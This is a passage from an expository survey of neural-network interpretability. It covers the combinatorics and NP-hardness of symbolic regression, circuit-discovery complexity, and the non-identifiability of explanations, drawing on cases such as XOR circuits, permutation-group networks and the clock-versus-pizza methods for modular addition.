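Many of these trees express the same function. The 36 trees with one operator give only 23 different functions because, for example, x₁ + x₂ equals x₂ + x₁ and x₁/x₁ equals x₂/x₂. Longer formulas have far more duplicates. A sum of six different terms can be written in 30,240 ways, counting every order and grouping. A program that recognised all duplicates would save a lot of work, but the number of different functions would still grow exponentially. Morales and Sheppard (2025) note in *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression* that duplicates also make the best formula harder to identify and add to the tendency of genetic searches to produce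 ever longer formulas. Their program discards some duplicates, for instance by treating a sine as a shifted cosine.

Real searches involve more candidates because they allow more operators and variables. The longest equation in a standard set of physics equations has 40 nodes. Even if the shape of its tree were already known, there would be about 1.4 × 10³² ways to fill in the operators and variables (Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues, 2026, *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*).

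### A proof that the search is hard

There are too many formulas to try them all, and even a cleverer method probably cannot be both fast and always right. Virgolin and Pissis (2022) show in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* that the search is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Here, "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast method.

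The proof starts from a problem that complexity theorists already know to be hard. The problem is to decide whether a target number can be reached by adding whole numbers from a given list, using each as often as needed. For example, 6, 9 and 20 can make 44 (6 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 20) but not 43.

Virgolin and Pissis turn this puzzle into a symbolic regression problem with a single row of data: x₁ = 6, x₂ = 9, x₃ = 20 and y = 43. The only operator is addition, so every possible formula adds up some number of copies of x₁, x₂ and x₃. A formula with zero error exists only if the puzzle has a solution. Any puzzle of this type converts in the same way, so a fast method that always found the best formula would solve all of them quickly.

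Real symbolic regression also allows constants, so the formula y = 43 would fit the single row of data perfectly. Virgolin and Pissis rule this out by adding a second row in which all the variables and y are zero. An added constant would make the formula wrong on that row, so it has to be zero, and the puzzle is as hard as before. The preprint *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also concludes that symbolic regression is NP-hard. It represents the space of formulas as a graph and relates the search to a known hard problem about finding trees in graphs.

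These results are about the worst case. The puzzle with 6, 9 and 20 is easy, and it becomes hard only for long lists of numbers with many digits. The conversion also requires a perfect fit, so it doesn't show how hard it is to find a formula that fits well but not perfectly.

Someone explaining a network also has an advantage over someone with a fixed table of data, because they can choose the inputs. Suppose a network computes m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + m₃x₃ with unknown whole numbers m₁, m₂ and m₃. Running it on (1, 0, 0) gives m₁, and two more runs give m₂ and m₃. Three runs therefore solve a problem that can be very hard with one row of data. This works only because we knew the function had this form, but several of the methods below use the same freedom to choose inputs.

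According to Virgolin and Pissis, practical programs either use rules of thumb, such as imitating evolution, which don't guarantee the best formula, or guarantee the best formula only within a small family.

### Finding the part to explain

Before fitting a formula to part of a network, someone has to choose the part. This is also a search, since a network with 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets of neurons. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how hard many versions of this search are for plain layered networks. In the versions below, a circuit is a set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when all other neurons are off.

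| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another | A fast method exists |
| Find a circuit of limited size that works on one given input | NP-hard, though a proposed circuit is quick to check |
| Find a circuit of limited size that works on every input | Harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit may be slow |
| Find a circuit of any size that works on one given input, and one neuron that it needs | A fast method exists |

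The hard versions don't become easy if the network is limited to a few layers, or if the circuit is allowed to exceed the smallest one by a fixed number of neurons.

Switching off neurons one at a time until the output changes is a quick way to find a circuit with one necessary neuron. The circuit just before the change still works, and it needs the neuron whose removal changed the output, though it may contain any number of others it could do without. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular automated method, which removes each component in turn if doing so has little effect, succeeds because it is well suited to this easier task. That would also explain why its circuits often include unnecessary parts and may fail on new inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops automated searches for circuits with provable guarantees, which give some assurance without solving the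 hardest versions of the problem.

Like the proof about formulas, these results describe the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have internal structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise.

### Gaps between formulas

People sometimes call the space of functions discontinuous. They may mean that there are gaps between formulas, that a single function can contain jumps, or that networks with similar functions can have very different weights. Each causes a different problem for the search.

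Gradient descent improves a formula through small adjustments, so it can tune the constants but not the structure, which changes in jumps. For example, replacing the plus sign in x₁ + x₂ with a multiplication sign changes the output at (10, 10) from 20 to 100 in a single step.

A search can still make single changes and keep the ones that help, but a change toward the right formula may not reduce the error. Suppose the target is sin 5x and the inputs are spread evenly between −π and π. The constant 0 has a mean squared error of 1/2. The formula sin x has the right structure and needs only a different constant, but its error is 1. Adjusting the constant in small steps hardly helps, because as c increases from 1 in sin cx, the error falls by less than 1% and then rises to 1.14 at c = 1.5. A search that discarded sin x at this stage would lose the right structure. Ibata and colleagues see this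 as a common weakness of existing methods, which do not reward a correct structure until its constants are also right.

### Functions with jumps and poles

A pole is a point where a function goes to infinity, as 1/x does at x = 0. Poles can block a search even when it has found the right structure. Suppose the data come from 1/(x − 2.5) at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the current formula is 1/(x − 0.5). To get from 0.5 to 2.5 in small steps, the constant has to pass 1 and 2. At each of these values, the formula divides by zero at a data point, so the error becomes infinite.

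Functions with jumps are hard to approximate when the target family contains only smooth functions. The sign function is −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. Between −1 and 1, the best cubic polynomial accounts for about 86% of its variance, and the best fifth-degree polynomial for only about 90%. The best cubic accounts for more than 99.99% of the variance of sin(πx/2), a smooth curve that also rises from −1 to 1. Adding the sign function to the family makes an exact fit possible, but this requires knowing to include it.

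Friction has a jump of this kind, since it reverses direction when a moving part does. In *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems*, Seabourne and Cicirello modelled an industrial robot arm with six joints, using a network with separate parts for the arm's inertia, potential energy and friction. They replaced each part with a formula by listing candidate terms, fitting a weighted sum of them, and repeatedly dropping those with small weights. This avoids most of the search, because the only choice is which terms to keep.

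The original network predicted the turning forces at the joints with an average R² of 88.8%. Using formulas for inertia and potential energy lowered this only to 88.4%, but using one for friction too lowered it to 81.5%. Seabourne and Cicirello say this seems to fit the general expectation that inertia and potential energy vary smoothly while friction is discontinuous and complicated.

The jump can't be the whole explanation, because the list of terms for friction included the sign function, which has that jump. The list for each joint had only one other term, proportional to the joint's speed, compared with 56 terms for potential energy. But adding more friction terms, including some that depended on the arm's position, didn't improve the result. The remaining difficulty probably comes from friction at low speeds, where the original network also made its largest errors. These scores compare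 predictions with measured forces, so they measure accuracy rather than fidelity to the network.

### Similar functions with very different weights

A small change to a network's weights changes its function only slightly. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, proved that the reverse fails for networks of a fixed size. Two networks can compute almost the same function even though no weights that produce one function are close to any weights that produce the other. They also proved that a sequence of functions can approach zero while the weights needed to produce them grow without limit.

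A network's function can get closer to zero while the weights needed to compute it get further from zero. Take a network with one input and a single layer of three ReLU neurons. Its output is zero except for a narrow tent 0.001 high, whose sides have a slope of 1,000. The slope of such a network can't exceed three times the square of its largest weight, so at least one weight must be larger than 18. Yet the output never differs by more than 0.001 from that of a network with all its weights at zero. For a tent 0.000001 high with a slope of a million, the difference is at most 0.000001, but at least one weight must be larger than 577.

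Comparing weights is therefore a poor way to decide whether two networks do the same thing. Petersen and colleagues also point out that a network may have a very small error while its weights are still far from the best ones. Since a small error leads to small steps, training may take a long time to reach them.

There may also be no best network to find. Two ReLU neurons can approximate a jump with a steep ramp from 0 to 1, and making the ramp steeper always reduces the mean squared error. But no ReLU network reaches zero error, because its output is continuous, so the search can keep improving the ramp forever while the weights grow. Petersen and colleagues proved that all commonly used types of network have this problem under squared error. This matters for explanation when the surrogate is itself a small network, because the target family may then have no closest member.

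### Splitting the search

The number of formulas grows exponentially with length, so searching for two short formulas takes far less computation than searching for one long one. Suppose the target has the form a(b(x)), with N candidates for a and N for b. Searching for the whole function means checking N² pairs. If we could search for a and b separately, we would check only 2N candidates. When the candidates for each are the 31 million trees with five operators, the number to check falls from about 10¹⁵ pairs to 63 million formulas.

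Separate searches are possible only if we can see the output of b. A table of inputs and final outputs doesn't include that output, but a network can supply it. Tan and colleagues show this with graph networks, building on 2020 work by Cranmer and co-workers. In a graph network for moving particles, an edge function takes the properties of two particles and returns a short list of numbers. The network adds up these lists over all the particles acting on a given particle, and another function turns the total into an acceleration. After training, SymTorch can fit a formula to the edge function alone.

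Tan and colleagues tried this on particles with electric charges, particles joined by springs, and particles that repel each other in two different ways that weaken with distance. They recovered the form of the force in all four cases, but they had to keep the edge function from spreading the force over more numbers than necessary. A force in a plane has two components, so it needs only two numbers. Earlier networks had this limit built in, which required knowing the number of dimensions beforehand. Tan and colleagues instead removed unneeded numbers during training.

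Symbolic regression on the raw data failed to find the forces. With 100 particles, the acceleration of one particle depends on the properties of all 100, and the data record only the combined effect of 99 separate forces. A candidate formula for a single force can't be tested separately, so the search has to get the whole expression right at once. Unless the operators include a sum over particles, the expression must also repeat the force formula 99 times.

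Splitting the function this way relies on knowing that particles act on each other in pairs and that their effects add up. The method has also worked when nobody knew the answer. According to Tan and colleagues, the 2020 work produced a new formula for the density of matter around clumps of dark matter, and it outperformed hand-designed models.

Networks can also help the search by supplying more data. Tan and colleagues trained networks on only ten measurements each of heat flow, a travelling wave and a damped oscillator, but penalised them for violating the known equations of motion or heat. The networks then generated more data for symbolic regression, which recovered the correct solution in all three cases. Much of this success came from the equations, since an ordinary network trained on the same ten measurements predicted much worse.

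### Detecting where a function splits

For many functions, nobody knows in advance how to split them into simpler parts. NestyNet-SR, a method by Ibata and colleagues, looks for splits by fitting a smooth network to the data and examining its derivatives. The mixed second derivative of f measures how the effect of x₁ changes as x₂ changes. If f is a sum of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂, this derivative is zero everywhere. If f is a product of two such functions, then f times the mixed derivative equals the slope in x₁ times the slope in x₂. For example, the mixed derivative of f = x₁x₂ is 1, so f isn't a sum. Its slopes in x₁ and x₂ are x₂ and x₁, and multiplying them gives x₁x₂, which equals f times the mixed derivative, so f is a product.

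One example from physics is μ√(B₁² + B₂² + B₃²), where μ is the strength of a magnet and the three Bs are the components of a magnetic field. The product test separates μ from the field. A further test shows that the function always increases fastest in the direction of the field, which happens only if it depends on the three components through B₁² + B₂² + B₃². The search over four variables then becomes two easy searches over one variable each.

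Ibata and colleagues say that errors of about 10% in the second derivatives make the tests unreliable, and that ordinary networks are generally not accurate enough. Their own type of network reduced the typical error in mixed derivatives by a factor of about 370, even compared with ordinary networks that had received extra training. The mixed-derivative test would be useless on plain ReLU networks because it would classify every one of them as a sum. Each piece of such a network's function is linear, so the mixed derivative is zero everywhere except at the boundaries between pieces. To explain an existing ReLU network this way, one would first have to fit a smooth network to it, which adds another approximation.

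NestyNet-SR also has a remedy for the problem with sin 5x. It searches for an inner expression, such as x₁x₂ or x₁/x₂. To score each candidate, it adjusts the constants in polynomials, powers, sine waves and other simple functions of that expression, then measures how well they fit the data. The right inner expression therefore scores well as soon as it is tried.

Morales and Sheppard instead divide the problem by variable. They start with a trained network, vary one variable while holding the others fixed, and look for a skeleton, which is a formula with placeholders for its constants. In their example, 5 log x₁ (sin(x₂²) + 1) − 4, the skeleton is c₁ log x₁ + c₂ when only x₁ changes and c₃ sin(x₂²) + c₄ when only x₂ changes.

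Fixing the other variables at a single set of values can be misleading. If x₂² equals 3π/2, then sin(x₂²) + 1 is zero, and x₁ appears to have no effect. Morales and Sheppard therefore fix the other variables at several random sets of values. They then use a transformer, which they trained on artificial formulas, to generate skeletons that could fit all the sets.

The skeletons still have to be combined, and more than one combination can fit them. The two above, for example, would also fit log x₁ + sin(x₂²). A genetic search tries different combinations, adding one variable at a time, and a last step fits the constants. Fixing inputs at random values may produce combinations that never occur in the training data, in which case the skeletons would partly describe how the network behaves out of distribution.

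### How often the search succeeds

By 2022, the widely used benchmark SRBench had compared more than 20 symbolic regression programs on over 250 datasets, according to Virgolin and Pissis. Several of the best programs used genetic search. SRBench includes 120 physics equations, for which a program succeeds only if it recovers the exact formula. Ibata and colleagues report that NestyNet-SR was the first method to recover all 120 from data without noise. Morales and Sheppard report a high recovery rate on similar physics equations. On separate test problems, with and without noise, they found that their method consistently recovered the original structure, while the six competing methods often didn't.

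Both groups tested their own programs, so independent tests would be valuable. The 120 equations also suit NestyNet-SR, because physics equations very often split into simpler parts and the program looks for such splits. Even so, a perfect score on formulas with up to 40 nodes shows that a search can succeed despite the enormous number of candidates when a short formula exists and the data are clean. It doesn't show how often a short formula exists for a trained network.

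### Smoothing over the gaps

Another approach is to connect formulas with a continuous parameter so that gradient descent can move between them. The expression (1 − a)(x₁ + x₂) + a(x₁ − x₂) is a sum when a = 0 and a difference when a = 1. Because a can also take any value in between, training can adjust it in small steps. The difficulty comes at the end, when someone has to choose one operator. If the target is x₁ + 0.2x₂, training settles on a = 0.4. Rounding a to 0 gives x₁ + x₂, in which x₂ has five times its correct weight.

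Kolmogorov–Arnold networks apply a similar idea to the functions inside a formula. Each connection in such a network has an adjustable curve instead of a weight, and the neurons only add their inputs. Training shapes the curves in small steps, and the user can then replace each curve with a familiar function that resembles it, such as a square or a sine. The choice between functions is still discrete, but the user makes it for one curve at a time, and a curve in one variable is easy to plot and compare with familiar functions.

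The resulting formula can be correct and still hard to recognise. A network whose neurons only add has to build multiplication out of other operations, for example by computing (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4, which equals x₁x₂. Someone reading the curves would see four straight lines and two parabolas, and have to work out that together they multiply.

### Explanations too long to read

Most of these methods look for a formula short enough for a person to understand. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, has questioned whether this is necessary. Its founder, Paul Christiano, argued in 2022 that if we could formally define a good explanation, finding one would become a well-posed search problem. A computer could propose, score and improve explanations without anyone reading them, so an explanation could be as long and complicated as the network itself.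 Christiano saw some reason to hope that the search would be feasible, but acknowledged that it might not be.

Removing the limit on length helps with functions that have no short form, but it doesn't make the search easy. Symbolic regression is also well posed, and it is still NP-hard. The argument also depends on having a reliable way to check explanations. Results from Adolfi and colleagues suggest that checking can be a serious obstacle, because it is quick to check a circuit on one input but may not be quick to check it on every input. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center have therefore tried to develop a standard of argument weaker than proof, in which an explanation supports an estimate of the network's behaviour that later evidence can revise.

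A physicist looking for a law would have little use for an explanation that nobody can read. But a computer might still use it to monitor a network, for example by raising an alarm when the network gives a normal-looking answer that the explanation doesn't account for.

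## When several explanations fit the same network

Even if a search could check every candidate explanation of a network perfectly, several might pass every check. An explanation is identifiable only if the evidence rules out all the others, and researchers have found that it often doesn't, even for networks small enough to examine completely.

### Formulas that make the same decisions

Suppose a network classifies points by whether they lie less than 5 units from the origin. The rules x₁² + x₂² < 25 and √(x₁² + x₂²) < 5 agree at every point, so we can't tell from the network's decisions which quantity it uses.

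Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Regression Gradients*, writes a neural network classifier as sigmoid(φ(g(x))). Here g is the quantity behind the decision, such as x₁² + x₂², φ is an invertible function, meaning that its input can always be worked out from its output, and the sigmoid is a fixed S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Many different φ give the same decisions, so training may produce a very complicated one. A formula fitted directly to the network's output would have to reproduce φ as well as g, and φ may have no short formula even when g does.

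Wetzel therefore treats all functions of the form φ(g) as equivalent and looks for one that people can read. He recognises them by their gradients. The gradient of a function at a point is the list of its slopes, one for each input, and it points in the direction of fastest increase. By the chain rule, the gradient of φ(g) is the gradient of g multiplied by a single number, the slope of φ, so an increasing φ changes the gradient's length but not its direction. At the point (3, 4), x₁² + x₂² has the gradient (6, 8) and its square root has the gradient (0.6, 0.8). Scaled to length 1, both are (0.6, 0.8). The gradient of x₁ + x₂ scales to about (0.71, 0.71), so x₁ + x₂ is not equivalent to the other two.

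Wetzel trains a network, removes the final sigmoid and records the gradient's direction at each data point, skipping points where the network is almost certain of its answer. A modified PySR search then looks for a formula whose gradients point the same way. This gives g but not the threshold (25 or 5 in the example), which is easy to fit afterwards.

Wetzel tried this on six decision rules with two to six inputs. By his count, the method recovered four exactly and found good approximations to the other two. For one of those two, the true rule was u/v > 1, where u is a product of two inputs and v is a sum of two squares, and the search returned u − v. He thinks this is probably a Taylor approximation, a simpler formula that is accurate near one point. But when v is positive, u − v is above zero exactly when u/v is above 1, so the two formulas make the same decisions everywhere. Neither is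 a function of the other, so formulas that make the same decisions can differ by more than the choice of φ.

Gradients can distinguish these two formulas, but only away from the boundary between the classes. At u = v = 1, both have the gradient (1, −1) with respect to u and v. At u = 2 and v = 1, the ratio has the gradient (1, −2), while the difference still has (1, −1). Wetzel points out that training probably has little effect far from the boundary, because the network already classifies those points correctly. The network may therefore compute something there that matches neither formula.

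### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Looking inside the network provides more evidence, but it may not be enough to settle on one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list and test every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

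XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways. One is (x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂), and another is (x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (x₂ AND NOT x₁). Méloux and colleagues tried both main strategies in mechanistic interpretability to find out which gates the network uses and which neurons implement them.

The first strategy starts with the circuit. The researchers ran every possible sub-network on its own, kept those that computed XOR perfectly, and then tried to interpret each neuron in them as a logic gate. A single neuron can have more than one interpretation. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs outputs 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we count both 1 and 2 as "on", but an AND gate if we count only 2.

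The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. The researchers tested each match by intervening on the algorithm and the neurons together. Both algorithms they tried passed this test.

| Test | Explanations of the XOR network that passed |
|---|---|
| The circuit computes XOR on its own | 85 circuits |
| Every neuron in the circuit has a consistent interpretation as a gate | 45,543 interpretations, or about 536 per circuit |
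| Changes to the algorithm and to the neurons have the same effect | 159 ways of matching the two algorithms to neurons |

Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% did under the second. The counts for the first strategy are too low, because for these networks the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the components. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one either.

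XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so they provide very little evidence for choosing between explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute more gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but only up to four gates. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. They acknowledge that these are toy networks but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

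This ambiguity arises when someone says what a part of the network computes, as researchers do when they split a search into parts. It doesn't affect a functional explanation of the whole network, because the small network computes XOR under every surviving explanation.

### Whether one explanation is enough

Méloux and colleagues suggest that people may not need a unique explanation. Someone who wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make all the same predictions. Two explanations of a network, however, may agree only on the inputs and interventions that someone has tested.

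For researchers who want a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues recommend stricter tests. These could require researchers to show that an explanation accounts for all of the network's internal states and that the parts it leaves out don't matter. They could also require several independent kinds of evidence.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue instead that each network has a single "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the internal structure it has learned. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's at every layer. A strict version of this standard would rule out both interpretations of the neuron that adds its inputs, because neither an AND gate nor an OR gate produces the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. But an explanation that has to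 match every internal value closely may not be much simpler than the network.

### Two accounts of the same networks

Two research teams reached different conclusions about networks that combine permutations. A permutation of five objects is like a shuffle of five cards. There are 120 possible shuffles, and doing two in a row has the same result as a single shuffle. Combined this way, the shuffles form a mathematical group called S₅. The network takes two shuffles, passes them through one hidden layer, and gives each of the 120 possible answers a score. It predicts the answer with the highest score.

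In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network multiplies matrices. Each shuffle corresponds to a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. In their account, the network converts the two inputs into matrices and multiplies them in the hidden layer. It then scores each candidate answer by multiplying the result by the matrix that undoes the candidate and adding up the diagonal. This sum, called the trace, counts the cards that end up where they started, which is all five for the right candidate and at most three for any other.

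Their network seemed to use a more compact, four-dimensional version of these matrices, along with a simpler rule about whether a shuffle is odd or even. These two patterns explained 84.8% of the variance in its scores. Keeping only these patterns in the scores reduced the test error by 70%.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, 2023) trained the same type of network and found little sign of matrix multiplication. They noticed that neurons respond in nearly the same way to all the shuffles in a coset. For example, the 24 shuffles that move the card in place 5 to place 1 form a coset.

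They describe a typical neuron that detects whether the combined shuffle belongs to this coset. The first shuffle moves the card in place 5 somewhere, and the second brings a card from somewhere to place 1. Each shuffle contributes a number to the neuron.

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first shuffle moves the card in place 5 to this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| The second shuffle moves the card in this place to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

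The two numbers add up to zero exactly when the places match, meaning that the combined shuffle takes the card from place 5 to place 1. The ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, so the network needs more neurons with the signs reversed. There are 25 pairs of starting and finishing places, and knowing which of them apply is enough to identify the shuffle.

It is hard to tell the two accounts apart from the network's scores, because the trace equals the number of cosets of this kind that contain both the correct shuffle and the candidate. Each number is the count of cards that the two shuffles send to the same place.

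Stander and colleagues therefore intervened on 128 trained networks. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they reversed the signs of both contributions, which leaves the cancellation intact, but fell to zero when they reversed only one, which destroys it. They also replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, which keeps the information in negative totals. The average loss, a measure of error, fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They say the coset account predicts this improvement and the matrix account doesn't.

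### A test by proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated these interventions on a network they knew the coset account couldn't describe. The results were in the same direction, so such results are only weak evidence for the coset account.

They concluded that both earlier groups had described individual neurons correctly but hadn't worked out how the neurons combine. Both had missed a small set of arrows that the matrices rearrange among themselves. For shuffles of four cards, the arrows can point to the corners of a tetrahedron. For five cards, the simplest set has five evenly spaced arrows in four dimensions. A neuron's response to one input follows this pattern exactly when it fits both earlier descriptions, meaning that it comes from a single type of matrix and is constant on cosets.

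In the full account, the network has a neuron for every pair of arrows, so a set of five arrows requires 25 neurons. When all the pairs are present and the neurons share a direction, a candidate's score depends only on how the candidate differs from the right answer. The account also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional type of matrix much more often than another. The smallest set of arrows for the less common type has ten members, so that type needs 100 neurons.

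To test the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs about the network's accuracy. The proof has four steps.

1. Build an idealised network that follows the account exactly.
2. Calculate by how much its score for the right answer beats the next best score.
3. Work out the greatest possible difference between its scores and the real network's.
4. Count the inputs for which the winning margin is larger than that difference. The real network must be right on all of them.

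One could also measure accuracy by running the network on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles, but a good account should make this unnecessary. Under the arrows account, the idealised network has the same margin for every pair, so a single run is enough to check its accuracy.

Across 100 networks, the coset account never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%, while the arrows account guaranteed 50.4% on average. The arrows guarantee was close to 100% for roughly half the networks (at least 95% for 45 of them) and zero for most of the others. Computing it took about a third of the time needed to try every input. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks where it failed didn't fit their account, for example because some pairs of arrows were missing.

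A high guarantee is strong evidence for an account, since the account must capture enough of the real network for the proof to work. A guarantee of zero is harder to interpret, because Wu and colleagues had to turn an informal description of cosets into a precise calculation, and they acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. The coset account was also vague about details the proof needed, such as how the neurons' outputs affect the final scores. The result shows that the account is incomplete, but it doesn't show that the account is false.

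### The clock and the pizza

Researchers disagreed about what the same kind of shuffle network was doing, but different networks trained on modular addition do use different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59, much as a clock does with 12.

Nanda and co-workers had earlier found a method that Zhong and colleagues call the clock. The network places each number on a circle and adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates, using identities such as cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. Chughtai and colleagues showed that this is a special case of their matrix method, with rotations in place of shuffles.

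Some of the new networks placed the numbers on a circle but took the midpoint of the two being added, a method that Zhong and colleagues named the pizza. On a clock face, 1 + 5, 2 + 4 and 8 + 10 all give 6. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie towards 3, and the midpoint of 8 and 10 lies towards 9. All three are on the line through 3 and 9, so the line identifies the answer. To treat the two ends of the line alike, the network needs absolute values, which a pair of ReLUs can compute easily.

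The pizza method works poorly for two numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 6 and 12 have the same midpoint as 1 and 7, although their sums modulo 12 are 6 and 8. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. One pizza network was right only 32.8% of the time with a single circle, but 91.4% with three.

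For inputs a and b and a candidate answer c, one circle gives these scores, where w is a constant that sets the spacing of the numbers:

- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both methods can reach 100% accuracy, but we can distinguish them by their scores, because only the pizza's score for the right answer depends on the distance between a and b. Zhong and colleagues also compared how the scores change when the point for a or the point for b is moved slightly. In the pizza, both changes have the same effect, because the midpoint depends equally on the two points. In the clock, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. On a scale where 100% means identical effects, the similarity was 99.37% for their example pizza network and 33.36% for their clock network.

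Which method a network learns depends partly on its design. Attention makes multiplication easier, and as Zhong and colleagues strengthened it, networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza method to the clock method. Some seemed to combine the two. But only about a third of the successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clear circles, which both methods require, and 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers did. An explanation that is right for one network may therefore be wrong for another that does the same task with perfect accuracy.

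Zhong and colleagues also fitted both formulas to the pizza network's scores, one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance, but the clock formula still explained about 75%. Someone who knew only the clock formula could easily have thought it fit reasonably well.

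## How the preference for familiar forms enters

When several explanations fit a network about equally well, people tend to choose the one whose form they already know. An analyst who knew only the clock method might have accepted its 75% fit to the pizza network. Both early accounts of the shuffle networks used standard ideas from group theory. Familiarity also matters before the search for a formula begins, because the analyst decides what the formula may contain.

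### Choices that decide the result

In symbolic regression, the analyst chooses the input variables, the permitted operators, the measure of complexity, a formula from the Pareto front, and a name for the result. Any of these choices can change the explanation.

The preference can enter through the choice of input variables. Suppose a network computes a force that weakens with the square of the distance from the origin. If the analyst supplies the distance r, the formula is k/r², which has five nodes and is easier to find than the nine-node formula in coordinates, k/(x₁² + x₂²). But supplying only r assumes that direction doesn't matter. If the network's force varied slightly with direction, no formula in r could reveal it.

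Which of two formulas counts as simpler depends on how we measure complexity. If we count nodes and write the cube as repeated multiplication, sin x has a complexity of two and x − 0.17x³ has a complexity of nine. An analyst who considers sines exotic could count each one as ten units, which would make the cubic simpler. Gambhir and colleagues point out that ordinary curve fitting is symbolic regression with a very strict limit on complexity.

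Choosing a simpler formula from the Pareto front can leave out part of what the network computes. In SymTorch's particle example, an analyst unwilling to read a formula with more than 14 nodes would have chosen one for the force that ignores the particles' vertical separation and has four times the error of the 18-node formula.

The last step is to name the formula, and the name often adds a claim that the fit doesn't support. Gambhir and colleagues imagine a search that returns V(r) = −GMm/r + α/r³ from data on gravity. The first term is Newton's. A physicist who knew only Newton's theory could blame the complexity measure for letting in a spurious term, trust the model less, or conclude that the theory is incomplete. Physicists now know that general relativity adds a term of this form when it describes an orbit, so they would probably keep it, even though the formula fits the data equally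 well in every case.

### Sine or polynomial

The permitted operators can have the largest effect. Suppose a network's output is almost equal to sin x, and we fit a formula to it between −π/2 and π/2. If the operators include sine, the search should return sin x. If they include only addition, subtraction and multiplication, it might return x − x³/6 + x⁵/120, the first three terms of the infinite series for sine. The two formulas differ by less than 0.005 within the fitted range, but the difference grows quickly outside it.

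| x | sin x | x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 |
|---|---|---|
| π/2 | 1 | 1.005 |
| π | 0 | 0.52 |
| 3π/2 | −1 | 6.6 |
| 2π | 0 | 46.5 |

Far enough from zero, the output of a ReLU network follows a straight line. Someone who reads the sine would wrongly expect the output to repeat forever, and someone who reads the polynomial would wrongly expect it to grow faster and faster.

Adding sine to the list of operators doesn't always help either. Between −1 and 1, sin x stays within 0.009 of the cubic x − x³/6. If a network computed that cubic, a search that rewards brevity and only sees inputs in this range would probably still report sin x, because it is a much shorter expression. The two functions differ widely outside the range; at x = 3, the cubic is −1.5 and the sine is 0.14.

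### What people expect a function to look like

Psychologists have measured some of these preferences directly. In 1932 Frederic Bartlett asked people to reproduce something from memory and gave each reproduction to the next person to remember. The reproductions drifted towards what the participants already expected. *Iterated learning* (Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky, 2007) used a similar method with functions. Each participant learned how one quantity depended on another and then took a test. Their answers, including any mistakes, became the next participant's training examples. According to a summary in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, the answers drifted towards preferred forms, such as an upward-sloping straight line, whatever function the first participant had seen.

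For example, suppose there are only two possible relationships, and learners consider a positive line four times as likely as the alternative before they see any data. Suppose also that a learner's examples point to the wrong relationship one time in ten. Each learner uses Bayes's rule to combine the examples with the prior expectation, then picks a relationship at random with the resulting probabilities. If the chain starts from the alternative, the first learner has a 37% chance of picking the positive line. The chance rises to 57% for the second learner and 77% for the fifth, and it settles at 80%, the probability learners gave the positive line before seeing any data.

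That interpretation depends on how people choose. If every learner in this example picked the likelier relationship, the chain would settle at 50%, even with the same prior belief. *Homogeneity of Memory Errors in Abstract Visual Pattern Recall* raises the related difficulty of separating two reasons straight lines may survive. People may find them easier to learn, or they may guess a straight line when they have forgotten what they saw.

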